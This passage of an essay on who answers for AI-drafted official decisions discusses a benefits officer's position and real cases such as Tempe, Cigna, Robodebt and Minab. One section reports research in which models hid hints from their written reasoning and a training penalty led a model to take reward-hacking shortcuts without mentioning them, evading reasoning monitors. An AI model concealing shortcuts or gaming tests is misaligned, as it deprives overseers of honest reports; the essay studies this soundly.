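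Lima and colleagues argue mainly from concepts and from studies of how people blame machines, so they do not show how often explanations shift blame in practice. They also do not refute Baum and colleagues, since a signer with no explanation is hardly better placed to answer. But Lima and colleagues' warning suggests that a system's explanation should add to what a signer must answer for only if she had the time, knowledge and authority to act on it.

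### When repeating a reason is enough

If the officer reads the draft's reason aloud to the tribunal, whether she has given an account depends on the kind of reason.

If a refusal drafted by software states that the claim arrived a week after the deadline, the signer can check the date on the form. If the date is right and the law allows no exceptions, the reason supports the refusal, whoever wrote it. A minister can likewise defend a policy in words that an official wrote. But a true reason can be a pretext. An applicant may have less experience than the others even though the system ranked her last for something else. An agency that enforced its deadline only against claimants from one district would also have to explain why it singled them out.

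A reason such as "the claimant will be fit for work within six months" is different, because the officer cannot independently confirm it. Her answer depends on the system that made the forecast, so she needs grounds for thinking that the system is reliable. If she also says why the system made the forecast, she needs grounds for thinking that the stated reason influenced it.

A tribunal can test how much the officer understands by changing the facts, for example by asking whether she would still have refused if the surgeon's letter had been a month more recent. A pathologist in court can usually answer such a question, and the judge can follow the reply. The officer could type it into the system, but she would get another paragraph she cannot assess. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, warn that an assessor may mistake rehearsed responses for understanding. An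 officer who has signed hundreds of similar refusals could sound fluent without understanding the reasons for them.

### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

A signer who lacks reasons of her own could repeat the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, but that reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers added hints to the questions they gave to models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that model changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four.

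Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a high score without properly doing the task, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. In the passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes from the report, Google gives these results:

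| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words associated with shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of shortcuts are a fair measure of how many the model took, it took about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen much less talk of shortcuts and might have thought the model had improved.

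In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was not part of any model Google released, so the percentages do not describe a product an agency could buy. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An agency that buys software elsewhere would have to ask whether the developer followed the same policy, because the officer could not tell by reading drafts.

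Written reasoning is still useful. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60 per cent of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that could also read the reasoning caught 95 per cent. A confession in the text is strong evidence that something went wrong, but a respectable explanation is much weaker evidence that nothing did.

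Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that an AI system's stated reasons can serve as an account for auditors, even if the system made them up after choosing what to do. They treat the system as a "proxy actor" and point out that a forum cannot look inside a human official's head either, so it has to judge the explanation the official offers.

The comparison omits that a forum can hold a person to her explanation, compare it with her emails and punish her for lying. Nobody is answerable for the software's explanation in this way unless a person adopts it, and the officer would be adopting an explanation she cannot check.

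*Follow the Norm* also gives her a reason for caution. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of three open models on rules about fairness and cheating from online forums, or on inverted forms of those rules, and gave the models 100 moral dilemmas. The models trained on the inverted rules tended to give self-interested justifications, such as hiding something to avoid bad consequences. Changing the standing instructions could bring out or suppress these justifications. So the agency could change the reasons its officers repeat by editing instructions they never see. Stated reasons seem much more useful to an auditor, who can compare thousands of them with the training data and the instructions, than to someone defending one refusal.

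### A proof that nobody has to read

A signer can sometimes answer for work she has not read, and with more certainty than if she had read it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A person reading one line a second would need 590 eight-hour days to finish it.

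Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that they generally use a computer. If someone asks Alpöge whether his proof is correct, he can point to the checker.

His answer would be a good one because other people can test each part of it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified four things:

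1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, as experts had confirmed.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people reported after trying it.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers, some of which outsiders wrote in other programming languages.

The fourth point matters because a checker can fail. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) recounts how a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem, passed both Lean and a separate checker that summer by exploiting a bug. Lean's creator then had to answer for the tool. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes several additional checkers. One comes with a formal proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming the underlying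 set theory is consistent. A translation of that checker into another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs it.

The third point matters because passing a check establishes only what was checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the post from which the communities took their four criteria, warns that readers need to run some tests before relying on AI-written code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post reports that for about 38 of 290 recent OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Someone who signed for that paper because "it was checked in Lean" would have been relying on a valid check of the corollary, not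 of the paper's main theorem.

Even a perfect check does not explain the result. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the checks show that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. Mathematicians may badly want that explanation, but they have lost nothing because of the theorem, whereas the claimant has lost her income and wants to know why, as well as whether the agency made a mistake.

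### Which decisions have a checker

Alpöge's answer depends on features that few official decisions share. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement before anyone proved it. The check applies to the proof itself, whereas a track record shows only how often a system has been right in other cases. Checking the proof also takes far less work than finding it, and the result does not depend on trusting Claude.

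A benefits refusal can rest on several kinds of reason, and some have a checker of sorts.

| Reason for the refusal | What could check it | What the officer could then say |
|---|---|---|
| The form was late | The date on which it arrived | That it was late, with proof |
| Income is over the limit | Payslips and simple arithmetic | That the sum is right, if the payslips are complete and belong to the claimant |
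| The claimant will be fit for work within six months | Nothing on the day of the refusal | That the system predicted it |
| Her account of her pain is unconvincing | No agreed test, only another person's judgement | What she made of the evidence, if she has read the file |

The agency could use this difference. If 240 of the officer's 400 daily refusals rest entirely on dates and sums, an ordinary program could check those, leaving her with 160 drafts and three minutes for each. That is an improvement, but a proper review takes 40 minutes.

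Managers could make the remaining decisions checkable too by replacing the forecast with a rule that denies benefits to anyone who saw a doctor fewer than four times last year. A computer could verify each refusal perfectly, and the officer could prove that she had applied the rule. But eligibility under the law presumably depends on whether people can work, and the rule would refuse someone who was too ill to travel to the doctor, who would then go hungry. As with the Lean code that proves a corollary, the computer would verify something other than what was required.

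Calling a refusal "verified" can therefore mean very little. The claimant's lawyer should ask what the agency verified, just as the Lean community asked which theorem the code proved. If the agency verified only that the software produced the draft in the approved format and that the score was above the threshold, nobody has yet checked whether the claimant can work.

### Dividing the account

Where no checker exists, several people might each supply part of the account. Societies already deal with complicated failures this way. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) gives the example of a collapsed bridge. If investigators find that one beam failed, they ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the designers specified the wrong size, the builders installed it improperly or somebody allowed too much traffic. Each question has its own standard and its own person to answer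 it. Nobody expects the inspector who signed the final certificate to know how the steelworks tempers its steel.

Johnson expects accountability for algorithms to look more like this than like the accountability of a political leader. The software cannot be one of the parties, so the people who answer have to be those who design it and those who use it. For the benefits agency, the division might look like this:

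| Who answers | For what | What a tribunal could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | The model | Which claims did you train it on, where does it do badly, and what did you change in the last update? |
| The deployer | Its use | Why use it for refusals, what trials did you see, and which claims go to a person? |
| The signer | The procedure | Did you open the file, notice the surgeon's letter and follow the rule for conflicting evidence? |

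The officer can answer the questions in the last row without understanding the forecast, and she would not have to pretend that she could answer the others. This is a large improvement on sending her to the tribunal alone, and it addresses the problem of many hands by providing something like a list of witnesses.

Relying on reasons supplied by others works for bridges partly because engineers have agreed standards for beams. In 2022, Johnson found hardly any equivalent standards for algorithms, such as settled norms for choosing data or for deciding when a model is accurate enough to use. Without such standards, a maker can describe exactly what it did and a tribunal may still be unable to say whether that was acceptable. Utah's requirements for its pilot prescribing programs show that a regulator can write such standards, at least for a few treatments.

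The parties may also concentrate on the wrong duties. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) divides responsibility into three dimensions: being the author of an action and liable for it, having a duty of care for some task, and having to justify one's conduct with good reasons. Buddeberg observes that discussion of AI has centred on authorship and liability and, to some extent, on justification. The duty of care deserves more attention here because much of what the maker and the deployer can usefully tell a tribunal concerns precautions they took or failed to take long before the officer saw the draft.

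### What gets lost on the way to the signature

Even if every contributor is competent, the account can become misleading as it passes between them. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how qualifications disappear as people and software summarise each other's work. An analyst may conclude with moderate confidence that an option is best if demand stays high and a certain supplier remains available. The executive may then read only that the analysis identified the best option, even if each summary along the way was reasonable.

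At the benefits agency, the company might report that its model is 94 per cent accurate for back injuries but that it never tested the model on mental illness. A manager's briefing includes the 94 per cent figure but omits the caveat. The officer's screen shows only "fit for work within six months", above the name of a man with severe depression. If a tribunal asks her about the prediction, she can repeat what she was told, but she will be wrong, and the company could have prevented her error with one sentence.

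Hill measures the problem by comparing the grounds that would warrant a decision with the grounds that the person authorising it can obtain, understand and challenge. By that measure, a signer can still be badly informed about an explainable system if somebody drops the warnings before they reach her, and she may be reasonably well informed about an opaque one if she receives its test results, limits and uncertainties intact. The theory is new and Hill has not tested it, but it helps explain why making the model explainable would only partly solve the officer's problem.

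The agency also needs people who can combine what different people know. According to Zhu and colleagues, an organisation understands something collectively if its members have complementary knowledge, can find and combine it, and can examine their disagreements. A folder of documents is not enough. Members don't all need to know the same things, since a scientist and a community representative can each understand a technology well enough for their own responsibilities. But if the officer does not know whom to ask about depression, and the company's engineer has never heard from an officer, the agency lacks collective understanding even if someone has each relevant fact on file.

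Zhu and colleagues add that ignorance does not always excuse an organisation, because it may have been obliged to find out. The agency could not defend itself by saying that only the company knew the model's limits. It chose to use the model to refuse people benefits, so it should have insisted on learning those limits.

### The question that nobody answers

A divided account can still leave out the reason for the system's forecast. The maker may show that it trained and tested the model well, the deployer that the trials justified using it, and the officer that she followed every step of the procedure. After hearing all three, the claimant still does not know why the system predicted that she could work. Investigators can test a failed beam in a laboratory, but the company's engineers may be unable to explain why the model gave one woman the wrong forecast.

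The agency can supply the missing reasons by deciding the claim again. Someone competent would spend 40 minutes on the file, ignore the forecast and write their own reasons. The claimant would then get either her money or a justification for the refusal that somebody can defend under questioning. She may never learn what happened inside the model, but she probably did not want to. She had asked why she should not have the benefit, and a person who has considered her evidence can tell her.

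This remedy is less attractive where the system forecasts recovery better than any doctor, because a fresh human decision would come with clearer reasons but might be wrong more often. The agency then has to choose between the more accurate decision and one that somebody can justify to the individual claimant. When the person who authorises a decision cannot get adequate grounds for it, Hill advises limiting the decision's scope or making it easier to reverse. For instance, the agency could use the forecast to approve claims but never to refuse them, or keep paying claimants until an appeal is over.

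### What the signer must still be able to do

When others supply part of the account, the signer needs to know less, but she still has work that nobody else can do. Zhu and colleagues hold that accountability requires understanding suited to the responsibility assigned, access to the relevant evidence, authority to decide and an opportunity to respond. Hill similarly writes that authorisation is "more than obtaining a signature", and that whoever authorises an action must have an effective opportunity to alter, limit or refuse it.

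The officer must be able to see the claimant's file, what the system relied on, and what its maker knows about its weaknesses. She will not read all this evidence for every draft, but she should not need the company's permission to see it when something looks odd.

The signer must be able to question the evidence. If a forecast does not account for a surgeon's letter, someone at the agency or the company must have to reply to her before the refusal takes effect, and that reply must be able to change the result. A help desk that tells her the system is working normally is no use. She also needs enough training to recognise an evasive answer.

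She must also be able to refuse. A rejected draft has to go to someone with the time and competence to decide the claim properly. If the agency instead sends it to the next officer, who signs it in 72 seconds, her refusal has changed only the name on the letter. She also can't refuse freely if her managers count rejected drafts against her.

Refusing to sign drafts costs money. If the officer refused one draft in twenty, she would send 20 a day to reviewers. At 40 minutes each, they would take more than 13 hours, so the agency would need two reviewers for every officer. Without them, the rejected drafts would pile up, claimants would wait months for a decision, and her managers would soon ask her to sign a few more.

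## Who is blamed and who has to explain after real failures

Organisations have given real people jobs much like the hypothetical benefits officer's, and some of the resulting failures led to prosecutions, lawsuits or public inquiries. Who got the blame varied more than the idea of a moral crumple zone suggests. A safety driver was convicted of a crime, while doctors who reportedly signed thousands of denials without reading them seem to have faced no legal consequences.

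### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to an Associated Press report carried by LAist. Prosecutors said Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone, as FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment* reported.

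Vasquez could not inspect the software's reasoning, but she could watch the road and brake. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its 2019 report on the crash that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The board also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and ineffective supervision of drivers as contributing causes. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking when Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

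Only Vasquez was prosecuted. An Arizona prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged in 2020 with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

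Vasquez had far more control than the benefits officer and neglected her main task, so she deserved some of the blame. But no body with the power to punish both her and Uber questioned them both. The safety board examined Uber closely but has no power to fine or prosecute anyone. The criminal court could punish, but Vasquez was the only defendant, and because she pleaded guilty, no jury heard about the disabled brakes.

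### Cigna's doctors

At the American health insurer Cigna, software called PxDx flagged claims in which the procedure did not match a diagnosis on Cigna's list. The company's doctors were signers in the strict sense, because their approval turned a flag into a refusal to pay. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported for ProPublica that the doctors rejected claims on medical grounds without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told them.

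Cigna reportedly denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, with its doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. The benefits officer has sixty times as long for each of her drafts as Cigna's doctors spent on each denial.

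Cigna's doctors could presumably have judged whether a test made sense for a patient if they had opened the file, and Cigna could have given them time to do so.

Cigna rejects this account. In a court filing quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, the company called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were wrong about how PxDx works and when it is used. Cigna has also said that it uses the process for common, relatively cheap tests and only after patients have had them, so nobody goes without care. If that is right, a wrong denial does less harm than the article implies, though a patient may still get an unexpected bill for a claim that was denied without anyone reading the file.

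The patients sued Cigna, not the doctors. They allege that its policies falsely promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In effect, they accuse Cigna of presenting a signature as a review, which was the earlier test for laundering a decision. On 31 March 2025, a federal court allowed part of the class action to proceed without deciding whether Cigna had done anything wrong.

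### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went further and removed most of the human checking. From 2015, the government used software to compare the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, it often spread the annual figure evenly over the year and claimed back the apparent overpayment.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Anyone could spot the mistake from the payslips, but the scheme left recipients to find them, sometimes years later.

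Australia's Robodebt scheme wronged more than 500,000 people and ended in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful, according to the Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In the statement, the government accuses its predecessor's ministers of ignoring warnings from victims, public servants and legal experts. The accusation comes from political opponents, but the warnings suggest that some officials could see the problem and lacked the power to stop it.

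An Australian Royal Commission, which can compel witnesses and documents, publicly questioned those responsible, including several former ministers. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The New Daily (2023) reported that she criticised Scott Morrison, the minister who proposed the scheme and later became prime minister, for taking it to cabinet without necessary information about what it involved.

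Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. They were Morrison and five officials, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In March 2026 the commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. One, Mark Withnell, had misled officials in another department who were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission. The other, Serena Wilson, had in 2017 misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. According to the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026), the commission referred neither to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

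Both findings concerned people who gave a false account to a forum or to their colleagues. Misleading the Ombudsman obstructed one of the bodies that should have caught the error. The false information in 2015 also gave people higher up an excuse. Morrison argues in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, especially on technical matters, and that officials did not give accurate advice.

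This is the third view's defence, and it is reasonable for a minister whom officials misled. However, the two commissions asked different questions. A minister can fail to ask enough about a scheme without being corrupt, so the absence of corruption does not by itself answer Holmes's complaint. The Point (2026) reported that the Greens said the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free".

Taxpayers paid for most of the remedy. The government refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts, agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in a 2020 class action settlement, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. The two sums total less than A$1,200 per victim, based on the government's count of victims.

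### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, and in March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

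*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. American databases still listed the school site as a military facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017 and a 2018 satellite image showed playground markings. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled platform, which recommended it as a target for the first day.

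A person with a recent satellite image and a few minutes could have found the mistake, since the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against newer imagery. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because some of the target list was ready in advance and many people presumably worked on it in parallel, but Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for confirmation. US Central Command's group for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team had reviewed the site.

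The AI's role is in dispute. Bloomberg's sources said some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why they thought it would. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

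CNN's sources, however, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, with AI helping to find targets.

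Blame depends on which of these accounts is true. If staff trusted Maven, without grounds, to catch old records, they have to answer for relying on it. If they saw the warnings and carried on, they could have reviewed the target and chose not to, and the AI's part in the mistake is much smaller. The first account could be true of some staff and the second of others.

President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had hit the school, and more recently that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe the United States had committed a war crime, because it "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

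Nobody has yet had to explain the strike in public. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked about Maven's role, but as the minority party they could not issue subpoenas. The officer conducting the Pentagon's inquiry submitted a first version in April, which Central Command then held on to, lawmakers told CNN in a report carried by Egypt Independent. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that military leaders also delayed a standard intelligence review of the strike. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would stay secret until after the elections on 3 November. O'Connor reported that they were still unpublished on 26 November.

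Whoever approved the strike remains anonymous and has not absorbed the blame. The parents in Minab do not know whom to ask, or whether that person had time to check.

### A filing its signers could have checked

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026). AI had produced some of the errors, and opposing lawyers found them.

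Unlike the officer, a lawyer can review what she signs. Under American court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. She is trained to make that inquiry, and looking up a case takes minutes. Checking fifty citations at five minutes each would take just over four hours, which is inconvenient in an emergency but possible.

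Andrew Dietderich, a partner and co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised to the judge in a letter on 18 April (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). The firm listed the errors, checked its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI (Law360, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*). Dietderich also wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed its policies on AI use and that a second review had failed too (Mukunda, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*).

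This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the judge could question and penalise the firm, and a senior partner explained what had gone wrong. The explanation was also convenient for the firm's management, since it blamed staff for ignoring policies that the firm said were good. Nobody suggested that the software should answer for the motion.

Penalties for such mistakes can be light. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered another lawyer, who had not checked citations from an AI program, to take a course on AI and set up clear procedures at her firm. These orders make sense because the lawyer could follow them. A course would not give the benefits officer the additional 39 minutes she needs for each draft.

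### Whom observers blame in experiments

The real cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which details people were reacting to. Experiments can help by changing one detail at a time.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of each car, one in charge and the other able to intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. They blamed the machine less when a human and a machine both made mistakes.

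Both the car and the driver made mistakes in the Tempe crash, since the software failed to recognise Herzberg and Vasquez failed to look. Based on their experiment, Awad and colleagues warned that leaving safety standards for such cars to juries could be too lenient on manufacturers. Their participants read short descriptions and did not have to agree on a verdict, so the experiment is better evidence of people's first reactions than of what a jury would decide after a week of testimony.

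Researchers running medical experiments mainly ask participants about the human. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a story in which a patient was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient in three of the conditions.

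| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

Participants were much harder on a radiologist who had disagreed with a correct AI. For the brain bleed, the gap between the last two rows is 23 percentage points. Each of the five conditions had about 130 people per story, so the true gap could plausibly be from 11 to 34 points. Using an AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little or no protection compared with using no AI.

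A signer who approves a machine's bad decision is in the position described in the middle row. She can expect about as much blame as if she had made the mistake alone, but considerably more if she overrules the machine and it turns out to have been right. A signer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to agree with the machine.

An earlier experiment found a similar incentive. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard treatment than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment gave the doctor no comparable protection.

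Blame also seems to depend on how the signer uses the machine. A 2026 follow-up study by Bernstein and colleagues compared a radiologist who read a scan only alongside the AI's result to one who first read it without the AI. About three-quarters of participants sided with the patient in the first case and just over half in the second. People apparently give credit for an independent review even when it fails. The benefits officer has no time for such a review, and the earlier experiment with heart sounds suggests that doing one first does not necessarily make the final decision more accurate.

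Participants in the two radiology studies were not asked to divide the blame between the radiologist and the company that made the AI. The results therefore show what makes a signer look worse, but not whether people would have preferred to blame someone else.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Most signers never appear in court or in a newspaper. The best recent evidence about their everyday work comes from *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), a study that interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems they used regularly. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where AI scheduled work or guided management decisions. In interviews of about an hour and a half each, the workers described and demonstrated their systems.

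The bankers and loan officers were most like the benefits officer, because software approved or denied each loan and they had to tell the customer. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one said. Another recalled that the system had approved one friend and denied another in a very similar situation. All he could offer was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry."

Lee and colleagues call this position "explainer-of-record". Their broader term, accountability-authority asymmetry, means that workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide has moved to the AI. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the system had misjudged these customers, but they had few ways to record the circumstances or change the result.

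These workers wanted explanations they could pass on to customers, such as which factors had led to a denial and what the customer could change. These explanations would help a customer who intends to apply again, but they would not justify the denial.

The doctors' experience was different because they still made the final decision and overruling the AI was a normal part of their work. In management jobs, the AI's recommendation had become the default. A recruiting director said that once it appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

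If a signer has to explain herself only when she disagrees with the machine, her employer is asking her to explain the wrong decisions. A claimant whose benefits stop needs an explanation of the refusal the signer approved, but her managers ask only about refusals the machine recommended and she did not sign.

The study is small, and Lee and colleagues do not claim to have covered every kind of workplace. Its finance findings come from five people. The interviews were about daily work, not failures, so they show who has to explain but not who would be punished.

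### Control, closeness and power

The table sets the five cases side by side.

| Case | What the human could review | Who had to explain, and to whom | Who bore consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The road, but not the software | The driver to police and a court, Uber to safety investigators | The driver by conviction, Uber by settlement |
| Cigna | The patient's file, given time | Cigna to a federal court | No known penalty for the doctors |
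| Robodebt | Payslips, if anyone asked for them | Ministers and officials to a Royal Commission | Taxpayers, and the reputations of those criticised |
| Minab | Recent images of the site, given time | Nobody yet in public | Nobody publicly so far |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Every citation | A senior partner to the judge | The firm's reputation |

In Tempe, the person closest to the harm was blamed, but closeness explains the other cases poorly. The staff who answered the phones were closest to Robodebt's victims, but the formal findings went against senior officials. Cigna's patients sued the insurer, not the doctors who signed the denials, and at Sullivan & Cromwell a senior lawyer made the apology.

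Lack of power fits these cases somewhat better. Vasquez was probably the least powerful of the people who faced formal blame, and she is the only one known to have a criminal conviction. But she was also watching a screen instead of the road, so we cannot tell from her case whether a more powerful person would have been convicted for doing the same thing.

How much control people had does not reliably predict who is blamed and who is not. Uber's managers could have put a second person in the car, and whoever cut the civilian-harm teams before Minab could have kept them, but no one is known to have been penalized for either decision. Cigna's doctors could have opened a file, yet they also seem to have avoided any penalty.

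Somebody could prove a specific fault against each of the people who were punished or officially condemned. A camera inside the Uber car had filmed Vasquez looking down, and investigators could show that two Robodebt officials had misled people. Such faults are easier to prove than a bad decision about staffing or quotas, which may have been spread over several meetings. They are also easier to prove against people whose work the organisation records. An agency that logs how many seconds its officer spends on each draft is collecting evidence about her, but nobody times her managers' discussions about the quota.

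### Whether forums reach people higher up

The people questioned were more senior than those punished. The safety board examined Uber's management, and the Royal Commission questioned a former prime minister, but neither could impose a penalty. The bodies that could impose one had narrower questions to decide. The Arizona court had to judge one driver's conduct, and the anti-corruption commission had to decide whether six people had acted corruptly.

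Hearing from those at the top still matters a lot to the people harmed. Robodebt's victims learned how the scheme had reached cabinet and what ministers did not ask, which they could not have learned from the punishment of a junior official.

Accountability seems to reach the people at the top only when they do not control the forum. The Royal Commission into Robodebt was an election promise of the party that then replaced the government responsible for the scheme. In the Minab case, the administration that ordered the war also controls the inquiry and decides when to publish it. The more than 150 deaths there have so far received less public explanation than one invented citation in a bankruptcy case, so the scale of the harm does not seem to make up for the lack of an independent forum.

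### When makers and deployers paid

The organisation behind the system sometimes faces financial or legal consequences. Australia's government compensated Robodebt's victims, Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and an appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France over the crash of flight 447.

The closest comparison with Tempe is a case against Tesla. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using the company's Autopilot when he bent down to look for his dropped phone. The car hit two people and killed one, Naibel Benavides Leon. In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and made Tesla liable for about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

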